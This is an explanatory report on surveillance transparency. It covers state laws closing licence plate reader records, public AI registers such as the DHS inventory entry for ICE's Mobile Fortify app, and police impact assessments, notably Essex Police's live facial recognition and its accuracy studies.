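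MRSC's consultant thinks the exemption also covers scan data outside Flock's database, in alert emails and case files, though an agency would have to release the rest of the document. The consultant could not say whether it covers an officer's written description of what a camera recorded. Wilfully sharing scan data in breach of the law is a crime, so a cautious records clerk may well withhold any record that might be exempt.

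### Other states' secrecy laws

Several other states have closed plate reader records, some of them more completely than Washington. The first four rows rely on EFF's comparison.

| State | Whose records | What the law closes |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Any government agency | Data captured by plate readers or derived from them |
| Maryland | Not limited to one agency in EFF's account | Information gathered by plate readers |
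| Illinois | State Police | Information gathered by plate readers, or created by analysing it |
| Oklahoma | District attorneys' programme against uninsured drivers | Data that the programme collects, keeps or shares |
| Washington | State and local agencies | Scan data, but not search logs |
| Connecticut | Public agencies | Scan data, but not redacted search logs or most camera locations |

Georgia's law closes data "derived" from licence plate scans to the public, which can hide much more than drivers' movements. An agency could argue that this covers the share of scans that match a hot list or the number of misread plates, even though neither figure identifies anyone. Georgia also made it a misdemeanour to knowingly request police plate data for anything other than law enforcement, so a driver who asked for pictures of their own car might be committing a crime. Oklahoma's law is far narrower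 because it covers only one programme.

Arizona's Senate Bill 1111 would have closed captured license plate data to records requests and made some misuse of the data a felony. According to BillTrack50's *AZ SB1111* (2026), the bill stalled in the Senate in March 2026. It died when the legislature adjourned on 13 June.

Connecticut ended up with a more open law than EFF had feared. EFF had opposed Senate Bill 4, which as drafted would have closed license plate reader data, and anything created by analysing it, to the public. The governor signed a version of that bill, but the disclosure rules come from a different law, Public Act 26-14, according to Chen's (2026) summary for the legislature, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*.

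Since 1 October 2026, Public Act 26-14 has made scan data confidential, but search logs stay open once agencies remove the scan data from them. Camera locations are also open, unless the US Department of Homeland Security helped pay for the camera on condition that its location stay secret. People can still get the data on vehicles registered in their name. A request for other people's scans, like the one the journalist won in the Manchester case, would now fail.

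### Could a stalker file a records request?

Supporters of these laws say that open scan data would help people find their victims. Ramerman told Judge Wilson that a stalker could use Everett's footage to learn someone's daily routine, and that a suspicious spouse could track a partner. Wilson asked whether the city should be able to invade everybody's privacy while nobody else had access. Wilson's question is a good argument against having the cameras, but it doesn't address the risks of releasing the footage.

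A case from Spokane County shows how releasing license-plate camera records could help a stalker. InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license-plate cameras that could aid stalkers* describes how Jim Leighty, an activist, asked the county where its cameras had recorded a particular vehicle in early December 2025. A private company used the vehicle to carry immigration detainees, and Leighty wanted to work out the vehicle's schedule. He received the one sighting on record in a little under a month. Leighty's purpose was political, but a violent former partner who knew a woman's plate number could have sent the same request.

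Before releasing the record, the county telephoned Leighty and warned the transport company. It also checked requesters' names against a list of people under protective orders, but a requester could stay anonymous, and the list would not cover a victim who had never sought a protective order. For anonymous requests, the county planned to contact the vehicle's owner, who could then ask a court to block the release, so a victim would have to go to court to keep the record from a stalker.

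InvestigateWest points out that the best-known stalking cases involved police officers, not people making records requests. Those cases are a strong reason to keep search logs open, but they are only weak evidence that it is safe to release scan data. Less than five months passed between the Skagit ruling and the new law, so few stalkers would have had time to learn that they could request scan data.

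EFF agrees that nobody should be able to get records of everyone else's movements, but it opposes withholding all scan data. It wants agencies and courts to weigh privacy against the public interest in each case. An agency might release the times and places of scans without the plate numbers, or only totals and error rates. EFF also wants laws to state that removing identities from a database counts as redaction rather than creating a new record. Otherwise an agency could withhold the raw data as private and then refuse to anonymise it because that would be extra work.

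This approach is convincing for search logs and totals, but less so for photographs. A former husband could probably still recognise his ex-wife's car by its dents and bumper stickers if the plate were blacked out. Even a list of times and places might show when the only resident of a quiet lane leaves for work.

Connecticut's rule for people's own vehicles avoids much of this danger. It also addresses a problem EFF raised about shared cars by requiring consent from anyone else the vehicle is registered to before the agency releases the data. This prevents an abusive husband from using a jointly registered car's records to track his wife. Washington could have adopted the same rule without exposing anyone else's movements.

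### Answers that come too late

Most of these disputes lasted far longer than plate reader images do.

| Request | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leighty, Spokane County | Just under a month | One sighting |
| Rodriguez, Stanwood | About 7 months to the ruling | No images, because the system had deleted them |
| Rodriguez, Everett | 9 months to the ruling | A $25,000 settlement about a year after the request |
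| Commuter, Boulder | Almost 11 months, and undecided | No images so far |
| Amnesty, New York | About 2 years to the order, more than 5 to publication | More than 2,700 documents |
| ACLU, Massachusetts | More than 5 years to the ruling | An order to release locations and redacted logs |
| EFF and ACLU, Los Angeles | About 5 years to the ruling | No data with the ruling itself |

Contracts and emails can survive a long lawsuit, and Amnesty's documents were still worth reading after five years. But Washington's agencies have to keep search logs for only two years, so the logs could be gone before a dispute as long as the one in Massachusetts ended, unless the agency set them aside. Scan data are gone within weeks, usually before a judge has heard about the case.

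A requester can ask the agency to preserve the images when filing a request, and a Washington city that let images be deleted while a request was open risked a fine. But an agency needs time to notice the request and contact Flock. Boulder's police took a week to answer the commuter, and Flock kept images for 30 days at the time. Flock has since announced a seven-day limit, under which every image that existed when he asked would have been gone by the time the police replied.

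## What do public AI registers disclose about surveillance?

Most public AI registers contain little about surveillance. Even the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes far more about its AI than British police forces do, did not list a facial recognition app until seven months after a leak had revealed it. These gaps matter because a records request works best when the person filing it already knows roughly what to ask for, and a register that lists a system lets anyone find that out beforehand without a lawyer.

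### What an entry contains

Amsterdam and Helsinki published AI registers in 2020, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) counts them among the earliest. *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst et al.) quotes one statement of the aim, which is to document "the decisions and assumptions that were made in the process of developing" an algorithm, and those made in running it and shutting it down. In theory, a resident who reads an entry learns who chose the system, what it is for and which data it uses, and so knows whom to question.

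Other governments ask their agencies for different details:

| Register | What an entry contains |
|---|---|
| New York City | The agency, the tool's name, usage data, and a short account of its purpose and workings |
| Britain | A short plain-language description, then a more detailed technical one |
| Canada | Name, description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results, developer, vendor, and any government collections of personal information that the system draws on |
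| US federal agencies | A summary, the AI technique and the source of the training data; for riskier systems, also the state of safeguards such as testing and appeals |

All four formats focus on the analytics and the data behind them. A resident who wants to know which officer searched for whom still needs a search log. The agency also writes its own register entry, so the entry has not necessarily been independently checked.

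### Do watchdogs find registers useful?

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, studied Dutch registers using 27 interviews and 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that write and publish the registers, and others worked for oversight authorities or outside watchdog groups that might use them.

Public bodies disclosed selectively in the registers, and neither the watchdogs nor the oversight authorities interviewed found the registers useful. The selectiveness is probably much of the reason, since watchdogs are most interested in the systems that an agency would rather not discuss. The interviews mostly supported researchers who thought that governments listed only politically harmless algorithms, with too little information to hold anyone to account. Other researchers had thought that registers helped public bodies to be open and so to earn trust.

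Nieuwenhuizen also found that registers may have a "disciplining effect" on agencies, leading them to use algorithms more responsibly. For instance, a French police official who had to list BriefCam's functions for publication might have noticed that an update had added facial recognition. But the evidence for this effect is thin, because it rests on interviews and documents, and public bodies have an interest in believing that their registers do some good. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the agencies but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

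### How many police and border systems do registers cover?

By September 2024, police forces had submitted only two records to Britain's national register. The government had launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the template for the register's records, in November 2021. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to an information request lists both police records. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police described a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse, and West Midlands Police described an analysis of sexual convictions. Both tools had been in the government's 2022 pilots, so no other force had submitted anything in the two years since.

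Neither record concerns facial recognition, although British police had been using it to search passport photographs since at least 2019. Essex Police had no record in the register but scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025, according to a Guardian figure in Statewatch's *England* (2026). The forces broke no rule by leaving these systems out. The department pointed out in its reply that the police operate independently of the government and did not have to complete the records. It added that every chief constable had signed a covenant on AI that adopts many features of the standard, but residents cannot use the covenant to look up a particular system.

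Police interviewees had mixed feelings about the register. Zilka and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies in early 2022. Many saw benefits, such as forces learning from one another's tools, but they also feared that the public would overestimate the dangers of police technology and that the forms would become a burden. One police interviewee expected that, if the standard became compulsory, some forces would use its exemptions more freely than others, as they already do with information requests. The interviewees had volunteered, so the police as a whole may be less keen than they were.

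In early 2026 the government announced plans for a separate public register of police AI. The register would also cover the steps forces took to make sure a tool was reliable before using it, which could help auditors a good deal. Statewatch reported that the government had given no further details by June. One important detail will be whether forces must list every tool or can choose which ones to list, as they do now.

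Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems. Das and colleagues read every entry and found that only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies were listed. Some of the other roughly 160 may use no AI, so their absence does not prove that they left systems out. Most of the entries are for office tools, and 86 percent of the systems are for government staff. The entries for 100 systems, about a quarter of the total, do not specify what data the systems use.

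The register should explain its few border systems more fully. The Canada Border Services Agency uses a tool called SSAName3 to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags. A traveller could not tell whether a flag automatically leads to a search or whether an officer may ignore it.

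Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, software that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. They could not find it, and say the department may have left it out or listed it under another name. Few entries had a completed impact assessment, although a government directive requires one for automated decision systems. They cite an earlier count by researchers at Western University, who found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4 percent).

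The European Union's AI Act provides for a two-part database of high-risk AI systems, one part public and one closed. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in the closed part, which only the European Commission and designated national authorities, such as data protection regulators, can read. Statewatch describes these systems as exempt from many of the Act's transparency requirements.

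Registration in the non-public part of the database could still help a regulator. An official list might have alerted France's CNIL to BriefCam years before Disclose did. But the police would have to register their software, and the French police had not declared BriefCam. The public could not spot such an omission because it cannot read that part of the database.

The Act's duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The database may therefore contain little about these systems before then.

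### Mobile Fortify, from leak to register

US federal agencies have had to publish AI inventories under a 2020 executive order that Congress later turned into law. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory covers law enforcement agencies such as ICE and Customs and Border Protection, which have no general exemption. MeriTalk, a trade news site, counted 30 uses of facial recognition in the January 2026 edition, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents identify people by pointing a phone at their faces.

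Mobile Fortify is a good test of the inventory because leaks and an internal document describe the same app. According to the entry DHS eventually published, ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. The public learned of it on 26 June, when 404 Media published *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, based on leaked emails. In one email, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, officers were told to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". The app relied on a system the government normally uses when travellers enter or leave the country.

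Three weeks later, 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* described the app's user manuals. An agent could compare a face with 200 million images and see the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge had decided they should be deported.

DHS also updated its inventory that July. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) lists Mobile Fortify among the apps DHS added the following January, so it was not in the July version. DHS may have compiled the July list before the app went live. Even so, people could learn more about Mobile Fortify that summer from the news than from the official inventory.

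404 Media also obtained a Privacy Threshold Analysis from CBP, which had developed the app. DHS uses this initial check to decide whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. According to the document, ICE can keep photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* reports that, according to the same document, ICE believes people cannot refuse a scan.

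In November 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and two dozen other groups wrote to DHS about the document. Privacy officers had concluded that Mobile Fortify required a full assessment but that existing assessments were sufficient. EPIC objected that one of these covered people ICE was already investigating or trying to deport, whereas agents could use Mobile Fortify on anybody they met. EPIC dates the document to 12 May 2025, eight days before ICE started using the app, while the Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists it under 1 February. Whichever date is right, DHS had a written account of the app before launch and could have published it.

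DHS finally listed Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, in its public AI inventory on 28 January 2026. The entry was the first official confirmation that the Japanese company NEC supplies the app's facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. DHS classed the app as "high-impact", its category for systems that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. But ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up monitoring for harm. It also had no fail-safe against serious errors and no appeal process for people the app affected. According to the entry, ICE "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app.

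The following week, Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used federal records to report a much larger number of images in the databases behind the app. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a search may cover only some of the databases.

| What the public learned | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ICE agents were using the app | Leaked emails | June 2025 |
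| The app could search 200 million images and return names, nationalities and deportation decisions | Leaked user manuals | July 2025 |
| ICE could keep photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens | Privacy document | By November 2025 |
| NEC supplied the facial recognition | DHS inventory | January 2026 |
| ICE had not tested the models or finished its safeguards | DHS inventory | January 2026 |
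| The databases held more than 1.2 billion face images | Federal records that Bloomberg reviewed | February 2026 |

The inventory was most valuable for listing unfinished safeguards. It has a field for each safeguard, so ICE had to state which ones it lacked. Leaked emails can reveal that an app exists, but they rarely reveal missing safeguards such as an appeal process. These admissions are also strong evidence, because an agency has little reason to invent its own failings.

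The entry still left out a lot. Biometric Update found no description of how Mobile Fortify fits together with CBP's databases and traveller-screening systems, so readers have to work this out from several separate entries. The inventory also did not give the number of scans, although DHS's second list, which covers ordinary office software such as transcription tools, includes the number of licences. People who attended a border security conference told 404 Media that an ICE official said there that agents had used the app more than 200,000 times.

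### What happened after the April deadline?

The White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to update its AI inventory by the same date, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department did not post the new version until July.

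The revised entry still lists Mobile Fortify as in use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), which dates the update to 12 June, quotes its answer on monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results from that monitoring and no accuracy figure. At 200,000 scans, even one wrong result in a thousand would affect up to 200 people:

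200,000 / 1,000 = 200

The answer may be true, since ICE was still developing the protocols in January and could have finished them by the summer. But the public cannot tell whether ICE met the April deadline. It might have finished on time without updating the inventory, continued operating with the safeguards unfinished, or received an exemption. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened to such systems between April and July.

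In the revision, DHS filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact systems between January and July. Publishing the blank fields may have helped prompt this, as Nieuwenhuizen's disciplining effect would suggest, but OMB's deadline could equally have done so without a public register. Unless the agency publishes the protocol or its results, a "yes" in a field shows only that somebody filled it in.

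### Fewer safeguards under a different label

An agency can also shorten an entry by reclassifying the system. Under OMB's rules, a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Certain uses, including many in law enforcement and biometrics, are presumed high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular system does not qualify, and the extra safeguards then no longer apply.

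In January, DHS had 51 active high-impact systems, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that were initially labeled high-impact but lost the label. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses AI to extract people's addresses for ICE officers from records such as warrants. DHS argued that the tool only produces addresses, which officers check before deciding what to do. That is a fair description of ELITE's role, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

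The categories also affect how to read a striking figure. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* found that the risk management fields appeared to be more than 80 percent empty across all records. Most of that would be expected, because DHS has to meet the full safeguards only for the high-impact systems. On January's figures, the rest make up:

(108 + 46) / 205 ≈ 75 percent

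The figure of 80 percent therefore suggests gaps in the high-impact entries too, but far fewer than it seems to at first.

The July revision moved several systems between categories:

| System | Change in July 2026 | Explanation from DHS |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | No longer high-impact; safeguard fields erased | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, which officers use with facial recognition to check visa applications for fraud | No longer high-impact | Its results are not a principal basis for any decision |
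| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | From in use back to pilot; safeguard fields erased | None |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration | Now high-impact | None, but DHS described its safeguards |

Tom Bowman, a lawyer at CDT, called the change to CBP's identity tool possibly the most troubling in the revision. CBP had filled in the safeguard fields in January, and he told FedScoop that it had now "deleted the evidence". CBP may have had a good reason for the downgrade, such as having limited what the tool does, but it did not give one. DHS explained the visa database's downgrade in a sentence.

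The licence plate tool, which ICE uses to find patterns in vehicles' movements, is more worrying for drivers. DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. In January, all its safeguard fields read "in-progress". In July, ICE called it a pilot and deleted those fields. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards, although agencies should still apply them where practicable. ICE gave no reason for the change. It may have scaled the tool back, or it may have relabelled a system that had missed the April deadline. The number of people using the tool before and after the change would help to settle this.

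Bowman called ICE's entry on the live translation tool it uses in immigration interviews "what a good disclosure looks like". The entry named Microsoft's Azure as the technology and described the risks and how ICE was reducing them. But it also gave a start date of June 2025, and the January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed. ICE had therefore used the tool for about a year before the public inventory showed it was in use.

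FedScoop found these changes by comparing the July inventory with January's. The July version alone lists the plate reader as a pilot with empty fields and gives no sign that it had been fully operational. Outsiders using a register for an audit therefore need to save dated copies, as researchers do with Chinese tenders.

New America, a think tank, reports in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* that in 2024 DHS first put 33 percent of its AI uses in the riskier categories then in use, then downgraded several of its immigration tools.

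### Complete forms and uninformative answers

According to EconoTimes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

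GAO and Levinson-Waldman and Stafford disagree partly because they applied different standards. GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether the systems worked. An entry that reads "in-progress" in every safeguard field is complete by that test, but it contains nothing that a person misidentified by the app could use. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford wanted enough detail for the public to judge each system's risks, which is the more useful standard for an outside audit.

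DHS has since made it easier to waive its own rules. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a directive that took effect in September 2026. The directive keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the ban, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Bowman objected that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and does not have to be disclosed to the public. An auditor who found an apparent breach might therefore have no way of knowing that an official had permitted it.

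### Transparency pages on a vendor's website

Some American police departments publish details of their licence plate readers on the vendor's website. A typical transparency page on Flock's site gives the number of cameras, how long the police keep sightings and which outside agencies have access. It also has totals for the previous 30 days, such as vehicles recorded, hot-list alerts and searches. Some pages include a shortened search log.

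These numbers are more specific and more current than most register entries. A resident can divide alerts by vehicles to find what share of passing cars set off an alert, but cannot tell how many of the alerts were correct.

No general law requires a police department to have a page, so a department with something to hide can choose not to have one. Flock controls the format of the pages, which is how it could trim the search logs there.

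The list of agencies with access can also be misleading. For the Washington police departments whose logs contained unexpected Border Patrol searches, even an honestly completed page based on their own sharing lists would have omitted the Border Patrol. Residents should check the list against the full network log where they can get it.

### Finding an entry that isn't there

Readers of a register can see when a field is blank, but not when an entire system has been left out. Mobile Fortify was missing from the July 2025 inventory and included in the January 2026 one, yet the earlier inventory looked just as complete. In every known case, people discovered the missing system through another source.

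An internal audit found the largest known set of omissions. In February 2025, the DHS inspector general reported that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public reporting, including ICE's facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). EconoTimes explains that these systems were on the department's internal inventory and that DHS had given no formal justification for leaving them out. The public could not compare the two lists as the inspector general could, because it did not have the internal inventory.

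Sometimes an agency admits that its register is incomplete. The Justice Department noted that it had withheld some information from its 315-entry inventory because of legal and policy restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Admitting this is better than saying nothing, but a count of the withheld systems, with the legal reason for each, would show outsiders how large the gap is without revealing what any system does.

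Other gaps arise from how officials decide what counts as AI. In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before it happens. Wilkinson asked how this fitted with the surveillance ban. ICE replied that it would assess the AI involved "to the extent that" the company used any. If officials decide that the software is not AI, the system may never need an inventory entry, however many people it is used to monitor. Inventories can also include systems that are not AI. GAO found in an earlier review that this was true of one of the two cybersecurity systems in the DHS inventory.

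Systems that go by more than one name are even harder to find in a register. A privacy document from September 2025 describes a facial recognition app called the Task Force Module, which ICE provides to local police who work with the agency. Biometric Update believes that this is Mobile Fortify under another name (*ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*). A resident who searched a register for one name could wrongly conclude that the app was missing when it was listed under the other. Das and colleagues could not rule out that Chinook was also listed under a different name.

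Outsiders can best check a register by building a second list of systems from contracts, leaks and information requests, then looking for each one in the register. In July 2026 a leaked document listed dozens of surveillance tools available to ICE, according to Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026). The Western University researchers already have their own list of 303 Canadian tools, which somebody could match against the government's 409. Outsiders could then ask the relevant department about each tool that appeared only on their list. The comparison would still miss any system on neither list.

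## Do impact assessments expose problems before people are affected?

A public register may show that an agency has finished an impact assessment, but only the assessment itself can show how thoroughly the agency looked for problems. Essex Police, a force east of London, had an assessment on file when it began scanning faces from vans in August 2024. The assessment did not mention that the software recognised some groups better than others, which the force learned from a test it ran six months later.

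### Four models

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal officials assess a project by answering around a hundred questions, such as how long the effects of a decision last and whether the people affected are especially vulnerable. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. The software may make decisions alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

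Officials also earn points for safeguards. If they collect at least 80 percent of the available points, the risk score falls by 15 percent. A system with a score of 54 percent would then drop from Level III, which starts at 51 percent, to Level II:

54 × 0.85 ≈ 46

The department's self-reported safeguards now allowed the software to decide without a human. The directive also applies only to federal bodies, so it does not cover a city police force's cameras.

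European data protection law requires a police force to write an assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe what the force will do, the risks and the safeguards. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. Essex Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* includes instructions for staff to write so that "someone with no prior knowledge could easily understand", and names an assistant chief constable as the project's sponsor.

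Police forces sometimes publish impact assessments unfinished. In Norfolk and Suffolk Constabularies' *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, the space for the approval date still reads "DD/MM/YYYY". The form gives February 2025 as the date when live facial recognition will start, and February 2026 as the date when staff submitted the form for internal review. One of the years may be a typing error, but if both are correct, staff submitted the form a year after the planned start.

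The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights assessment for public bodies that use high-risk AI. They must set out how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The EU has postponed this duty and others to December 2027.

The Act has separate rules for the police. As Gikay (2025) explains, it lets them use live facial recognition for serious crimes such as terrorism. A force must first complete a rights assessment and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency it can start scanning and ask for permission within 24 hours. The police, unlike other public bodies, don't have to put a summary of their assessment in the EU's database, so even officials who can read the closed part of the database would not find one there.

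In the United States, federal agencies must assess each high-impact system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. An official must also formally accept the remaining risk. ICE used Mobile Fortify without having finished its assessment. These requirements do not apply to local police.

Under all four models, the agency that wants to use the system writes the assessment. The models differ more in who reviews it and who gets to read it:

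| Model | Who reviews it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Qualified experts, from Level II upwards | Yes, departments must publish the result |
| European data protection assessment | The agency's data protection officer, and the regulator if a high risk remains | Only if the agency chooses to publish it |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | The agency notifies a national regulator | A summary, except for police systems |
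| US assessment for high-impact AI | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | Not by rule, though the inventory gives its status |

A rule to publish does not guarantee publication, as Canada's many missing assessments show.

### Why a court can reject an assessment

British police forces also write equality impact assessments to show they have met the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions could affect people of different races, sexes, ages and so on. A force that neglects the duty can lose in court, as South Wales Police did in August 2020.

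Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached his right to privacy because its rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate because the force had wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe anyone's privacy rights.

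The equality ruling is the most useful to outside auditors. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* quotes the judges calling the equality duty a "duty of process and not outcome". Bridges therefore did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. He won on this point because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges held that a police force cannot pass its legal duty to a supplier.

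After *Bridges*, a challenger can attack an assessment by showing what the police force failed to investigate, which takes much less evidence than measuring the software's errors. But a force that investigates properly, finds a disparity and considers it seriously may meet the equality duty and keep using the software.

### What Essex had written

Big Brother Watch obtained the Essex equality assessment through a freedom of information request and shared it with Computer Weekly. It publicised Computer Weekly's report on 23 May 2025 in *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition*, and by then the vans had scanned about 1.7 million faces.

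| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Essex starts using live facial recognition |
| October 2024 | Officers approach the wrong person after a false alert, the first on record |
| February 2025 | Cambridge researchers test the system with 188 actors |
| May 2025 | The press reports on the equality assessment |
| 18–26 August 2025 | Three more false alerts, after which deployments stop |
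| November 2025 | The data protection regulator audits the force |
| March 2026 | The force publishes two accuracy studies, and the regulator discloses the pause |
| April 2026 | Deployments resume |

In the assessment, Essex Police promised to set the match threshold "at 0.6 or above", where false alerts would be equally common across demographic groups. But that figure came from a National Physical Laboratory test of NEC software, which the forces in London and South Wales used. Essex had bought its software from Corsight. Scores from two companies' software are not comparable, so the NEC test could not show which threshold would be fair in Essex.

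In *Equality impact assessment*, a revised version of the document, Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings (2026) gives the threshold as 55 out of 100 at every deployment. Jennings also writes this as ".55", so it appears to be on the same scale as the 0.6 minimum. If it is, Essex had also been running its vans below its own minimum.

Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, called the original assessment "clearly inadequate". She slightly overstated the problem when she said it relied exclusively on tests of other software, because the force had also cited two American tests of Corsight's own software, though it was too reassured by both.

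The first was by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Essex reported a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which it said, on the supplier's word, was the lowest of any software tested. Jennings shows where the number comes from. The software wrongly matched Black women at a rate of 0.0011 and White women at 0.0005, and the differential is one minus the other. Subtracting two small numbers always gives a small number. Dividing them shows that the error rate for Black women was more than double:

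0.0011 / 0.0005 = 2.2

Computer Weekly could not find the 0.0006 figure on NIST's website, but it did find another measure, the false match rate of the worst-affected group divided by that of the least-affected. Corsight's ratio was 113, and at least 21 algorithms did better. NIST also confirmed that the figure Essex quoted came from comparing one face with one other, whereas the vans compare each passer-by with a list of about 2,000.

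The second test, by the Department of Homeland Security, measured how often the software recognised people correctly, but not whether false matches were more common for some groups.

Essex Police told Big Brother Watch that, as of 16 January 2025, it had neither done nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. But Jennings lists two days of trials with police officers in July 2024, and dates the Cambridge testing from December 2024. The force may not have counted the July trials as formal, and the December date may mark the start of planning. Either way, it had been scanning the public for months without an independent test of the system in its own vans.

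Essex also relied on advice from an ethics committee. The assessment did not mention protests, but minutes released to Big Brother Watch show that a committee member asked how the force would avoid a "chilling presence" at protests and community events. The officer answered "that's a pretty good point, actually" and made a note.

### Why did Essex stop?

The revised assessment's version history lists a new version dated 27 May 2025, four days after Big Brother Watch publicised the story. The force kept using the vans for another three months, with the last deployment before the pause on 26 August. It has given more than one reason for stopping.

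Jennings first links the pause to three false alerts in nine days, after only one in the previous year, but later in the same document lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police's later account, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), mentions only the study. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the cause as "potential accuracy and bias risks", which would cover both the false alerts and the study. The two reasons are compatible, since the force could have received the study shortly before or after the false alerts.

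It is unclear whether the disclosure in May caused the pause. The force told Biometric Update that the pause was not directly related to criticism of the assessment, according to *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. When Computer Weekly asked whether the criticism or the study had prompted the decision, the force pointed to the study. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes the specific cause as unclear.

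The disclosure also can't have led to the Cambridge test, because the actors had walked past the cameras three months earlier. Big Brother Watch was asking the force about testing by January, so its questions could have helped prompt the test, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, almost seven months after it began, when the ICO published its audit of the force. Big Brother Watch (2026) said that its warnings had "now been borne out", but only after the vans had scanned 2.5 million faces. That figure counts people each time the cameras saw their faces.

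### Two tests of the same software

The Cambridge researchers, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, arranged for paid actors to walk past police vans in Chelmsford. Because they knew which actors were on the watchlist, they could count how many the system missed. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on street footage recorded in 2022 to test NEC's software, instead of staging new walks.

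| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Test subjects | 188 | 401 |
| People on the watchlist correctly identified | 50.7 percent | 89 percent |
| Difference by ethnicity | About 10 more in every 100 Black people identified than White people | 94 percent of Black men identified, 86 percent of White men |
| Was the difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |
| Difference by sex | Men identified more often than women | Not statistically significant |

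Both results are for the threshold Essex used. The studies are more alike than the force's description of them suggests. It told reporters that the first had found potential bias and the second had found no statistically relevant bias. In both, the software was best at recognising Black men, and the gaps were similar, at 8 to 10 percentage points, although one compares men and the other both sexes.

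A difference that is not statistically significant could plausibly be due to chance, but it may still be real. The laboratory's test included only 51 Black men and 86 White men, so it could have missed a real gap of this size. Together, the two results make it likely that the software finds Black men more readily.

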